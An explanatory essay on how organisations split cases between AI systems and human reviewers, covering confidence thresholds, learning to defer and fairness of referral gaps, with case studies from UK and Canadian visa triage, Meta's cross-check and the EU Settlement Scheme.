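# Unfair treatment and manipulation where AI hands cases to humans

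## How a system divides cases between machine and human

Many organisations let software decide some cases and leave the rest to staff. On online platforms, an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen what remains (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*). Fraud detection works the same way but with far fewer people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of analysts who have time to review perhaps 5% of thousands of purchases a day.

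The routing rule determines whether a case takes the automated route, where the machine's output settles it, or the human route, where a person decides it. Sending a case from the machine to a person is called deferral, or referral when an office does the sending. The referral rate is the share of cases that go to people.

Some organisations instead have a person decide every case, with the software's suggestion on the screen. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) argue for splitting the cases between person and software, because people rely too much on suggestions that are wrong and because the two together rarely do better than either alone.

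### Three kinds of line

An organisation can draw the line between the two routes in at least three ways:

- By the amount of data. A lender sends an applicant to a loan officer if her credit file covers less than a year.
- By the model's confidence. A hospital accepts a software audit of a patient's record if the software's confidence is 0.90 or more, and otherwise gives the audit to a clinician.
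- By the category of case. A benefits office has a caseworker decide every claim that follows a death in the family, whatever the software's output.

Lines based on data or category can filter cases before they reach the model, so the office can always say why a case went where it did. A line based on confidence can be applied only after the model has produced an output. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that may decline to answer, that a separate filter cannot use the model's output to identify its likely mistakes.

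The survey also separates two reasons for declining a case. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot determine the right answer from the facts it has, and more training data often will not help, for example when two applicants look identical on the form but deserve different answers.

A short record can make a case novel or ambiguous. The case is novel if the model was trained on few short records. Even if it was trained on thousands, the case may still be ambiguous because the fact that would settle it is missing. The remedy for novelty is to train on more people like this one, while the remedy for ambiguity is to ask this person for another document. This is a reason to doubt a rule that only counts months on file, since it doesn't distinguish between the two problems.

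### Confidence, calibration and coverage

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to its answer. For a classifier, it is usually the highest probability the model assigns to any possible answer. Developers can also prompt a language model to state its confidence as a number. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the model gives a score out of 100, and a correction fitted on separate questions brings that score closer to the model's real success rate. The confidence threshold is the level below which a case goes to a person. Letting a model answer only when its confidence reaches that level is called selective prediction.

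Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if the two are equal at every confidence level. For example, of 1,000 answers it gives at 0.80 confidence, 800 should be right.

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models, since superseded, and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The benchmark's other main finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is weaker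 than it sounds, because both models had a Brier score of 0.103.

A threshold's coverage is the share of cases the machine settles, or one minus the referral rate. Its selective accuracy is the machine's accuracy on those cases. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 cases right if it settled them all. If the threshold leaves 70 cases to the machine, and it gets 66 of those right, coverage is 70% and selective accuracy is about 94%. If the model ranked cases perfectly, all 80 right answers would come above all 20 wrong ones, and the machine could settle 80 cases without a mistake.

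Better calibration mostly does not bring a model closer to that ideal. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that a correction which moves scores up or down without changing their order leaves the same 70 cases at the top. On a standard set of images, the usual correction made confidence match accuracy more closely but barely improved the choice of cases to keep. Averaging five separately trained networks did improve that choice, because averaging reorders the cases. Calibration still matters to anyone who fixes a threshold at a number such as 0.90, because it determines what accuracy that score corresponds to and how many cases clear the threshold.

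The quality of the ranking can cost a good deal of staff time. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with a confidence threshold to decide which audits went to a clinician. They computed the reliability of the whole arrangement as

coverage × selective accuracy + referral rate × human accuracy on the referred cases.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a combined accuracy of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of audits with the first system but only 29.6% with the second, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 audits. The comparison depends on an assumed success rate for the clinicians, and an office that copies the method should measure the success rate of its own reviewers. People may well do worse on referred cases than on average ones, since the threshold picks out hard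 cases.

### The basic rule for abstaining

The standard way to set the threshold is Chow's rule, under which the system hands a case to a human when the expected loss from a machine error exceeds the loss from having a human decide. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem from 1957 in work on character recognition.

Write *p* for the probability that the machine is right, *E* for the cost of a machine error and *H* for the cost of a human decision. The expected cost of letting the machine decide is (1 − *p*) × *E*. The machine should keep the case if that is less than *H*, which rearranges to

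*p* > 1 − *H*/*E*.

*Odds Law* (2026) sets the confidence threshold at 1 minus the cost of a human decision divided by the cost of a machine error. If a caseworker's decision costs a benefits office 50 euros and a wrong decision by the machine costs 500 euros in appeals, corrections and hardship, the threshold is 1 − 50/500 = 0.90. At a confidence of 0.94, the expected cost of error is 30 euros, so the machine decides the case. At 0.80, the expected cost is 100 euros, so the case goes to a person.

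The threshold is easy to calculate, but the costs it depends on are hard to estimate. If an error actually costs 1,000 euros, the threshold rises to 0.95; if it costs 200, it falls to 0.75. In the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) lists setting these costs among the main practical difficulties of selective prediction, and notes that different kinds of error can have very different costs. In a benefits office, a wrongful refusal may do far more harm than a wrongful payment. If a wrongful refusal costs 1,000 euros and a wrongful payment 250, the office needs a threshold of 0.95 for proposed refusals and 0.80 for proposed approvals.

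The rule also assumes that *p* is accurate. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 are right only 80% of the time, each one has an expected error cost of 100 euros, twice the cost of having a caseworker decide the case.

### Counting the human's mistakes as well

Chow's rule treats a human decision as something with a fixed price. In practice people make mistakes too, and more on some kinds of case than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer to deal with this. The method trains the routing rule on data about where the human, as well as the model, tends to be right. Its objective is to minimise

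(the machine's losses on the cases it keeps) + (the human's losses on the cases it passes on).

Let *r* be 1 if a case goes to the human and 0 if the machine handles it. The loss on one case is (1 − *r*) × (machine's loss) + *r* × (human's loss), and training minimizes the total loss over all cases.

Mozannar and Sontag worked out the best possible rule for dividing cases when all mistakes are equally bad and human time is not counted. The expected number of mistakes is a sum over cases, so the rule can choose, for each case separately, the route less likely to lead to a mistake. If the machine is right with probability *p* and the human with probability *q*, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *p* if the machine keeps the case and 1 − *q* if it defers. The case should therefore go to the human only if *q* is at least as large as *p*.

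This can lead to the opposite choice from a confidence threshold. If a well-calibrated model is 70% sure on each of 100 cases and the available reviewer would be right 60% of the time, a threshold of 0.90 sends all of them to the reviewer, who gets 40 wrong, when the model would have got 30 wrong. Madras and colleagues give a medical example in which a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, so the model should answer despite its low confidence.

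Human time also costs money. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) includes a charge in its objective for each case sent to a human, so the system defers a case only if the expected saving from fewer errors covers the charge. At the benefits office's prices, and with human errors as costly as machine errors, the machine's expected cost on a case it is 70% likely to get right is 150 euros. The reviewer who is right 60% of the time costs 50 euros in time and 200 in expected errors. Deferral is worthwhile only if the reviewer is right at least 80% of the time.

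The threshold of 0.90 is correct only if the reviewer never errs. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time on every case, a human decision costs 50 + 25 = 75 euros on average, and the threshold drops to 0.85. Madras and colleagues proved that if the human's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the abstention rule with a different penalty for abstaining. When human accuracy varies from case to case, a single threshold on the machine's confidence is not enough.

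Learning to defer is not used everywhere, chiefly because of the data it needs. Leitão and colleagues observe that the method requires a human decision on every training case, while real reviewers mostly see the cases on which the model was unsure. An office in that position knows little about how its staff would do on the rest. Leitão and colleagues also warn that a model trained together with the routing rule can specialise in the cases it keeps, which makes it of little use on the others if reviewers are suddenly unavailable.

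Reviewers also have limited hours, so Mozannar and colleagues cap the share of cases that may go to people. A reviewer's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues propose a routing rule that tracks the reviewer's recent record, though they tested it on simulated reviewers.

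For most offices, a confidence threshold is the realistic starting point because it is cheap and needs no record of human decisions. Offices should still estimate how often reviewers are right on the cases they receive, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a referral helps.

### The example office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 applications. The 8,000 applicants in Group A have long records, with years of tax returns, steady addresses and earlier claims. The 2,000 in Group B have short records, perhaps because they are young or recently arrived. The office sets the same confidence threshold, 0.90, for everyone.

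| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Coverage | 85% | 55% | 79% |
| Settled by the machine | 6,800 | 1,100 | 7,900 |
| Sent to people | 1,200 | 900 | 2,100 |
| Referral rate | 15% | 45% | 21% |
| Share of the human queue | 57% | 43% | 100% |

Group B makes up 20% of applicants but 43% of the human queue, so its members are three times as likely as other applicants to wait for a caseworker. The routing rule doesn't refer to groups or to the length of anyone's record. But the model's confidence is lower for people it has less information on, so a confidence threshold in effect sorts applicants by how much data the system has on them.

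A manager who looked only at the overall referral rate of 21% in the last column would miss the difference between the two groups. The table does not establish that the rule is unfair, since that depends on which route serves people better and how accurate each route is for each group. But any difference between the routes in speed, accuracy or generosity will affect the two groups unevenly.

### Who gains from moving the line

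Any such difference also gives people a reason to influence which route a case takes. Manipulation means changing how a case, model or procedure looks, without changing the underlying facts, to change the route.

Applicants want the route that is quicker or more likely to end in approval, and they can choose what to put on a form and how to word it. Intermediaries such as advisers, brokers and form-filling firms see hundreds of outcomes where a single applicant sees one, so they can work out roughly how the system divides cases and sell that knowledge. Outside attackers want false claims to get through without human review. Leitão and colleagues expect fraudsters to adapt to a detection system, and Hendrickx and colleagues include inputs built to mislead a classifier among the cases a model should decline.

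Reviewers and the institution also have interests in how cases are divided. Reviewers may want a shorter queue or easier cases, or a longer queue if their jobs depend on it. The institution saves money on every case the machine settles, and it may also prefer that some claims sit in a slow queue. Rabanser's thesis shows that an institution operating a model can deliberately lower the model's confidence for a chosen group. The system then declines to serve those people and appears merely cautious, while its overall accuracy stays high.

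## Find out which route serves the person better

At the example office, 45% of group B goes to a caseworker, against 15% of group A. That difference of 30 percentage points is the referral gap. As long as each route treats both groups alike, its effect is easy to calculate:

difference between the groups' average outcomes = referral gap × difference between the routes.

Before anyone calls a referral gap unfair, they should find out how each route affects people. Knowing this also helps predict which route applicants will try to get. They will want their cases to look simple if the machine is quick and generous, and complicated if caseworkers are more lenient.

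Suppose every applicant used to wait 20 days for a decision, but now the machine settles its cases at once and a caseworker takes 30 days.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Referral rate now | 15% | 45% | 21% |
| Average wait now | 4.5 days | 13.5 days | 6.3 days |
| People who wait 10 days longer than before | 1,200 | 900 | 2,100 |

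The office can truthfully announce that it has cut the average wait by more than two thirds, and both groups wait less on average. But everyone who still goes to a person, including nearly half of group B, waits 10 days longer than before. The two groups used to wait equally long. Now group B waits 9 days longer on average, which is the referral gap of 0.30 times the 30-day difference in waits between the routes.

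The office could have avoided making anyone worse off by keeping enough caseworkers to hold the human route at 20 days. The averages would then be 3 days for group A and 9 for group B, and group B would still gain less. In *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, an opinion piece in GovInsider, the AI specialist Roney Lima do Nascimento warns that a system can speed up 80% of cases while the other 20% get slower, and that the slowdown won't show in the average.

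### What to compare

Waiting time is the simplest thing to compare, provided the office measures how long the applicant waits. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used software since 2018 to sort visitor visa applications and approve part of the simplest ones. IRCC (2022) announced that the system made the assessment of routine files 87% faster. *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC*, by two of its officials (Laferrière and McPherson, 2019), had reported the same figure for a pilot on applications from China. The figure refers to officers' working time, which fell from 6 minutes 48 seconds per low-risk file to 52 seconds. An applicant who waits months for a visa benefits from those six minutes only if the queue gets shorter.

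Official waiting times can also leave out the slow cases. The UK visa service aimed to decide 90% of visit applications within three weeks, but it didn't count applications that staff marked as complex. The chief inspector of borders' report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), found that the Croydon office had wrongly used one such label on 33 of 88 applications in one month.

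Errors are harder to compare, because one route may be slower but more accurate. Suppose 100 people in group B are entitled to the benefit, and the machine would approve 80 of them, while a caseworker with time to ring an employer would approve 95. The human route then prevents 15 wrongful refusals, but all 100 people wait 30 days. At the 1,000 euros that the office earlier put on a wrongful refusal, the human route gains 15,000 euros, or 150 euros per applicant. It is better for an applicant if a day of waiting costs them less than 5 euros. That may be true of someone with savings but is unlikely for someone behind on the rent, so the same route can suit one member of a group and hurt another.

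A caseworker also has discretion, and can use it to accept an odd but truthful explanation that no form has a box for, or to refuse someone on an impression. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's visa triage, quotes an applicant's friend who was baffled by a refusal. The applicant had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours in Canada, and the officer refused the application on the grounds that this was not enough money for the trip.

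The routes can also differ in how much applicants have to prove themselves. The automated route often relies on records the state already holds. On the human route, applicants may have to find documents, as people without a sufficient tax or benefits record did under the UK's EU Settlement Scheme. This can take considerable work, and some people give up, which an office won't notice if it counts only approvals and refusals.

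Finally, the office should check what happens to a person while the case waits. Do Nascimento suggests recording whether a benefit stops, a deadline keeps running or the application can expire. He proposes that harmful consequences should normally pause until a human has looked at the case. For someone renewing a benefit, continued payment would remove most of the harm from waiting, which would make the caseworker clearly the better route in the calculation above. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so the office would have to pay something provisionally to get the same effect.

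### Separate the route from the people on it

Comparing approval rates isn't enough to show which route serves people better, because the routing rule sends different people each way. If the machine approves 90% of its cases and caseworkers approve 60% of theirs, the human route looks harsher, but the cases referred to it may be weaker.

One remedy is to compare cases just above and just below the threshold, a method economists call regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 0.90, an application with a confidence of 0.89 goes to a caseworker, while a nearly identical one at 0.91 stays with the machine. Suppose the machine approves 410 of the 500 applications just above the threshold, and caseworkers approve 350 of the 500 just below it. The approval rates are 82% and 70% for people who hardly differ, so being sent to a caseworker probably lowers an applicant's chance of approval by about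 12 percentage points. This method works only if applicants can't nudge their own score past 0.90, and it provides little evidence about someone whose score is 0.50.

A random test is better where the office can run one. IRCC runs a partial version, redirecting a percentage of the applications that its software has selected for approval to full human review, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The department can learn from this whether officers would have turned down people whom the software lets through, but not how applicants the software doesn't select for approval would have fared without full review. To learn that, it would have to exempt a random few of them from full review, which is harder for a visa office to agree to.

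### When the human route brings suspicion

Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk. The tool put each application through a series of yes/no questions, informed by data on past immigration abuse, and rated it green, amber or red. An officer decided every application, and the rating determined whether the officer's check was light or heavy. For amber and red applications, officers could verify documents, telephone the employer or interview the sponsor in the UK.

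Bolt published figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017. The last column below assumes a working day of about seven and a half hours.

| Rating | Applications | Approved | Refused | Daily target per officer | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 75 | 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 25 | 18 minutes |

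Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. Red applications made up 27% of the total and about 74% of the refusals. The tool was meant to pick out applications likely to fail, so these figures do not show that the colour itself did harm. Nearly half of the red applicants got their visa, so officers did not treat the rating as final.

Bolt worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits the rating and overlook what doesn't. Croydon's procedures encouraged it. Managers had to review green refusals and red approvals, but not decisions that matched the colour. Officers who disagreed with the tool therefore created work for managers, and only five managers were there to check more than 3,600 such decisions in two months. Officers also had little time. In November 2016 officers in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day at the peak, or just over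 three minutes each. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend those decisions by pointing to the rating.

The ratings did not deserve that much trust. Staff at Croydon recalled that temporarily deleting one question had turned some green cases amber. In those two months, Croydon approved 72% of red applications for settlement (from people who wanted to live in the UK) and only 62.5% of amber ones, the reverse of what the colours implied. Bolt gave only the percentages, so they may be based on few applications.

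The dispute that ended the tool was about nationality. The Justice Gap's *Price and prejudice* reports that the Home Office admitted an applicant's nationality partly determined the rating. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases over technology, argued that this was discrimination. A Home Office spokesperson replied, in ITPro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims*, that the tool was used only to allocate applications, not to decide them.

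That reply works only if it makes no difference which queue an applicant lands in. Cori Crider, then Foxglove's director, argued that an officer with a heavy daily target would not look hard at green applications. The Croydon targets support her argument, since they gave a green case a third of the time of a red one. The extra time could have helped a red applicant whose papers merely looked odd. But a red applicant could also have to overcome a suspicion that someone with the same evidence and a different passport never faced.

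According to EIN, an immigration law news service, the Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after the legal action and replaced it with an "interim workflow routing solution". By the time of *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, a report from ICIBI, the inspectorate Bolt had led, the department had a "Complexity Application Routing Solution". Complexity is easier to defend than risk as a reason for sorting people, but it could also correlate with nationality if applicants from some countries have documents that are harder to verify. The comparison in the table therefore still applies.

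Human attention is an even clearer burden with the Home Office's marriage triage tool, which the department uses to identify couples whose planned marriage or civil partnership may be a sham. The tool is a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. A red rating can lead to an investigation, and couples are better off if officials leave them alone. Under the Immigration Act 2014, an investigation can also extend the notice period before the wedding from 28 days to 70.

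Legal Action Group, a legal publisher, describes how the Public Law Project, a legal charity, spent years extracting the details through freedom of information requests. The tool first relied on eight criteria, but the Home Office disclosed only two, the couple's age difference and their shared travel arrangements. Its equality assessment suggested that staff did not look at every red case before an investigation began. In early 2023 the department said that the tool now had six criteria and that a manual review of every red case had been mandatory since at least the end of 2021. Staff can therefore handle a case twice, first in a manual review that protects couples from a needless investigation, and then in the investigation, which is itself the burden. To judge the tool, we would need to know how many couples rated red the reviewers released, how many the investigators later cleared, and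 how long both steps took.

The same caution applies to any system that refers people because they look suspicious, such as the UK model that flags claims for benefit advances as possible fraud.

### When only a person can refuse

Canada's visa software can approve part of an application but can't refuse one, whereas the British streaming tool only sorted applications. In the pilot that Laferrière and McPherson described, about 62% of online visitor visa applications from China were suitable for the model. The model approved the eligibility of the simplest ones, which made up 40% of all applications. Officers assessed the rest as usual, including the 38% that never entered the model. An officer then checked every applicant for security and criminal problems and made the final decision.

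Applicants whom the software does not approve automatically get the full human assessment that everyone got before. In principle, they are worse off only if the human queue slows down or if officers treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning.

IRCC has tried to prevent the second problem. Its official impact assessment, as Das and colleagues recount, states that officers do not see the triage rules or the results of the software's analysis. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, adds that officers are trained not to treat a missing approval as a reason to refuse. This is better than the British practice of putting a colour on the file. An officer who opens a file with eligibility undecided can still guess that the software has not approved it. But many files never go through the model, and the department deliberately redirects some that the software had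 selected for approval. The guess therefore reveals little about the applicant, which probably helps applicants.

The wait is a bigger concern. One of IRCC's examples of a routine applicant is someone it has approved to visit in the past 10 years, so first-time visitors are more likely to miss the quick route and need the full assessment. The department's suggested answer in the 2026 briefing was that complexity "will always be a key factor" in how long an application takes.

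The impact assessment rates the system at level 2 of 4, or moderate impact, and says it has "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. Das and colleagues compare these ratings with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. One poster reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but the department had refused them visitor visas. Other posts were about weddings, job offers and the start of a course. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment ignores the harm caused by delay, since the department can reverse a decision but may do so only after the birth or other event has passed.

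The posts show what a wait can do to people, but not how common such cases are or whether the triage caused them. Only about 5% of the posts belonged to the topics specific to visitor visas, and people who got a quick approval have little reason to ask strangers for advice. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* points out that no independent review has examined whether the triage produces uneven outcomes. In the article, the lawyer Yameena Ansari says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them. IRCC replied that its officers assess everyone fairly regardless of country of origin, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration.

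IRCC keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud, as its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains, but applicants try to work them out anyway. They ask one another whether a US visa will speed things up, how large a bank balance to show, and whether a family should apply together. Das and colleagues warn that such guesswork can encourage people to misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to verify and delays later applicants.

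The system is now much larger than the pilot. As of February 2026, IRCC had one model for visitor visa applications from China, another for those from India and a third for all other countries. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across several visa and residence programmes.

A route's effect on people can also change while its outward design stays the same. In summer 2024 the department changed its risk triage for high-risk countries and gave officers new guidance. IRCC (2025) reported a 16% higher refusal rate worldwide for that year, and an average of 9,000 investigations a month into misrepresentation. Several changes came at once, so the triage may have had little to do with the rise. But an applicant whose case went to an officer in late 2024 probably faced stricter judgment than a year earlier,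 and a 2023 comparison of the routes would have missed that.

### When human review is a privilege

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides the opposite case. Software or a single moderator could remove most users' posts at once. But under a programme called cross-check, Meta listed accounts belonging to politicians, celebrities, business partners and others, and gave their posts extra human review before removing any. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, examined the programme in an opinion of December 2022. Meta told the Board that a decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average.

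Here the delay helped the person who posted, because the post stayed up in the meantime, often during the days when it drew most of its readers. Anyone the post harmed was worse off for the delay. A five-day queue is bad for a benefits applicant but good for a celebrity whose post broke the rules. A high referral rate was therefore a sign of favourable treatment, and the people with reason to complain were ordinary users whose posts came down without a second look.

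By the time of the opinion, Meta had added a second kind of extra review. Any user's post could be eligible, and an algorithm chose which ones were reviewed. The Board still found that the programme mainly served Meta's business interests. It recommended that Meta hide serious violations during the review and separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for commercial ones. In 2023 Meta accepted most of the recommendations at least in part and kept the programme.

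### Is a person always the safer choice?

A person can spot an absurd result, listen to an explanation and answer for the decision afterwards. Many people would therefore say that a human decision is always the safer default, and that there is no need to compare the two routes. When the software is unsure and the stakes are high, sending the case to a person seems to have no drawback except the staff time it takes. Canada's rule that only officers may refuse visa applications rests on this idea, and it does prevent one serious harm, the refusal of a visa because of a software error that nobody looked at.

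But such a rule also puts the whole risk of refusal on the people who are referred. Suppose the example office adopts it, and caseworkers refuse a third of the cases they receive. The machine now refuses nobody, but the office still refuses 5% of group A and 15% of group B.

Whether the referral is to blame depends on what would have happened without it. If caseworkers would have refused the same people under the old system, the routing rule has done them no harm beyond any extra wait. But if the referral makes caseworkers warier, some people may be refused because of it. Suppose it leads caseworkers to refuse 4 in every 100 referred people whom they would otherwise have approved. That comes to 48 people in group A and 36 in group B, or 0.6% of group A and 1.8% of group B.

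It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Bolt described the danger of confirmation bias but did not measure it. The Canadian lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that officers become more likely to search for reasons to refuse once a system has flagged a file as high-risk. But she said she has seen the language of risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. The argument about delay is stronger because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what officers are thinking. A person in a 30-day queue waits 30 days even if the caseworker is fair.

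It still seems right to leave refusals to humans when a mistake could cost someone their income, but the office should not count the referral itself as a protection. It can keep the model's score off the file so that the caseworker judges the case without it, and it can treat the old 20-day wait as an upper limit. Do Nascimento would go further and have the office set a maximum age for any case in the queue, with a fixed trigger for adding staff, changing the threshold or pausing the automation.

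## Set the rule for people with little data on file

Some routing rules send people to a caseworker because the system has too little information about them. Such a rule may count months on file or, as at the example office, rely on the model's confidence. The people it sends may well still qualify.

A record can be thin for three different reasons:

- The person did little that anyone records. A woman who looks after her father without pay has no payslips.
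- The records exist but the system does not read them. Her child benefit payments sit in a database that the software never searches.
- The software searches the right records but fails to find her. She worked under her maiden name and applied under her married one.

If nothing was ever recorded about a person, she needs a way to submit other evidence. If her records exist but weren't read, the office can connect another database. If they didn't match her current name, the office can search again under her old one.

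Suppose the example office traces the cause of all 900 referrals in group B and finds that 450 people had little on record, 300 had records the system doesn't read, and 150 had records that failed to match. Fixing every mismatch would lower the group's referral rate from 45% to 37.5% at best. Reading the unread records as well could lower it to 22.5%, which is still above group A's 15%. The remaining referrals would be the 450 people with little on record, whom better use of databases can't help.

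### How British records become months of residence

The UK's EU Settlement Scheme is a large example of routing cases by data. After Brexit, EU citizens living in Britain and their families had to apply to the Home Office for the right to stay. Settled status is permanent and originally required five years of continuous residence. Pre-settled status is temporary, for people who have not lived in Britain that long or cannot yet prove it. By the end of 2025 the Home Office had given status to more than 5.8 million people, according to its *EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS) status automation update* (2026).

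The department checks residence against tax and benefit records. The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association described the process for a parliamentary debate in June 2019, in ILPA's *Briefing on Issues with the Automated Residency Checks*:

1. The applicant enters their name, any previous names, date of birth and, if they choose, their National Insurance number, which identifies them for tax and benefits.
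2. The software looks for a matching person in the tax records and marks the months for which it finds income.
3. If that gives less than five years, it searches the benefit records and adds months from those.
4. The Home Office combines the results.

The automated check produces a grid covering up to seven tax years, with a tick or a dash for each month. The Home Office's *How the automated check calculates the period of residence* explains that the applicant learns at once which periods need documents. The caseworker who then decides the application sees the ticks and dashes, but not the applicant's employer, income or type of benefit.

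Different records earned different numbers of ticks in 2019:

| Record | Months counted |
|---|---|
| A weekly or monthly payslip | The month of the payslip |
| A tax return with self-employment income | The whole tax year |
| State pension | None needed: the applicant was offered settled status |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, Maternity Allowance | Every month of the claim |
| Universal Credit, Housing Benefit, Carer's Allowance, disability benefits and some others, for 1 to 11 months | The first month only |
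| The same benefits, for 12 to 23 months | 12 |
| Working tax credit, child tax credit, child benefit | None |

A carer who received Carer's Allowance for 23 months therefore got credit for 12. If she had no other records, the remaining 11 months broke her continuous residence, because the rule at the time allowed at most 6 blank months in any 12. Someone with one weekly payslip in each of the 23 months got credit for them all.

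The Home Office defended these choices in its answer to a parliamentary question, published in Parallel Parliament's *Immigration*. It argued that people can receive most benefits without living in the country continuously, so a claim is strong evidence only if it lasts 12 months, and that payroll records already covered most people on working tax credit. It estimated from a sample of 10,000 earlier applications that tax credit data might help about 2% of resident EU citizens.

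The first argument is a reason to give little weight to a short claim, but not to make a carer who has already passed the 12-month mark lose the next 11 months, or to treat one week's wages as proof of a month of residence. And 2% is a substantial number in a scheme of this size. The department was planning for up to 3.6 million applicants, so 2% would be up to 72,000 people, although it had not checked how many could have proved continuous residence that way.

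Failures to match applicants with their records caused further gaps. The Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme* guidance on the check lists misspelt names, undeclared maiden names and wrong National Insurance numbers. It also lists records the check cannot use, such as a partner's benefit claim that included the applicant only as a dependant. The department won't tell applicants which problem they have because it fears an explanation could help identity thieves. ILPA replied that the department had not shown how such fraud would happen, and that applicants cannot find an error without being given reasons.

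Staff, at least, can tell a thin record from a missing one. HM Passport Office's *EU Settlement Scheme* (2025) guidance says a residence search returns "Not Met" if the person's records are too thin and "Not Found" if no record matches. For "Not Found", staff must search again under any previous name before asking for documents. Other offices should do the same, since repeating a search takes minutes and finding old payslips can take weeks. They could also tell applicants who have already proved their identity that no record matched, since this reveals little to a thief.

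### Who had to send documents

In two early trials of the scheme, 85% and 84% of decisions needed only the automated check or an existing residence document. Tomlinson, in *Quick and Uneasy Justice*, warns against reading much into these figures. The trials mainly covered people who worked or studied at hospitals and universities, or worked in social care, and most employees in those sectors have regular payslips.

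People with gaps in their records had to upload documents such as bank statements, tenancy agreements or letters from a doctor. ILPA expected the burden to fall heavily on women, who more often receive the family benefits that the check left out, and on disabled people, whose benefits the check counted less generously. ILPA was especially worried about victims of domestic abuse, whose abusers may still have their papers.

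*The Legacy of EU Citizenship Status in the EU Settlement Scheme* (Juverdeanu and Yong, 2026) examines the position of migrant women in "atypical work", meaning mainly part-time jobs, interrupted careers and unpaid care. The paper combines UK labour statistics with the Home Office's 2020 equality assessment. At the end of 2023, 25.3% of women aged 16 to 64 were neither working nor looking for work, compared with 18% of men. Among people in work, 37.4% of women were part-time, compared with 14% of men. Benefit records don't make up for missing work records either, since only 14% of unemployed EU migrants claimed benefits in 2022, compared with 31% of unemployed people born in the UK.

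The Home Office had accepted in its equality assessment that the check could disadvantage women who took maternity leave, changed their name on marriage or relied on the omitted benefits, but considered this justified because automation made the scheme simpler for most people. Juverdeanu and Yong reject that defence, arguing that it ignores women who are disadvantaged in several ways at once.

Their evidence shows why some women are at greater risk, but not how many the check affected. The part-time figures are weaker support than they look, because a woman who works one day a week all year has a payslip every month. The dashes in the grid come from time out of paid work. Juverdeanu and Yong asked the Home Office how many of 7.9 million applications had passed on records alone and how many had needed more, but the department replied that it did not hold that information. An office that wants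 to know whether its data rule is fair should log from the first day the reason for every request for documents.

### Waiting for a caseworker

In March 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain, published an inquiry into delays in the scheme. The software checks other departments' records, then sorts applications by complexity into green, amber and red. Cases then wait in a queue, mostly in order of application date, until a caseworker is free.

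The authority examined a sample of cases in January 2024. Some had waited three to four months for a caseworker to check eligibility, and some had waited up to nine months at the criminal records stage. Caseworkers had put some applications in the wrong queue and asked some people for evidence they had already sent. The authority saw no sign that staff looked through new applications for simple cases they could decide quickly. It concluded that some delays broke the agreement that protects these citizens' rights.

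The sample was small and contained only cases at least six months old, so it can't show how long a typical applicant waited. By the end of 2024 the Home Office had decided 98% of all applications. The inquiry named insufficient evidence as one of the main causes of long delays, along with criminal checks and safeguarding concerns, but its data were too poor to compare groups of applicants. It recommended that the department start collecting data that would allow such comparisons.

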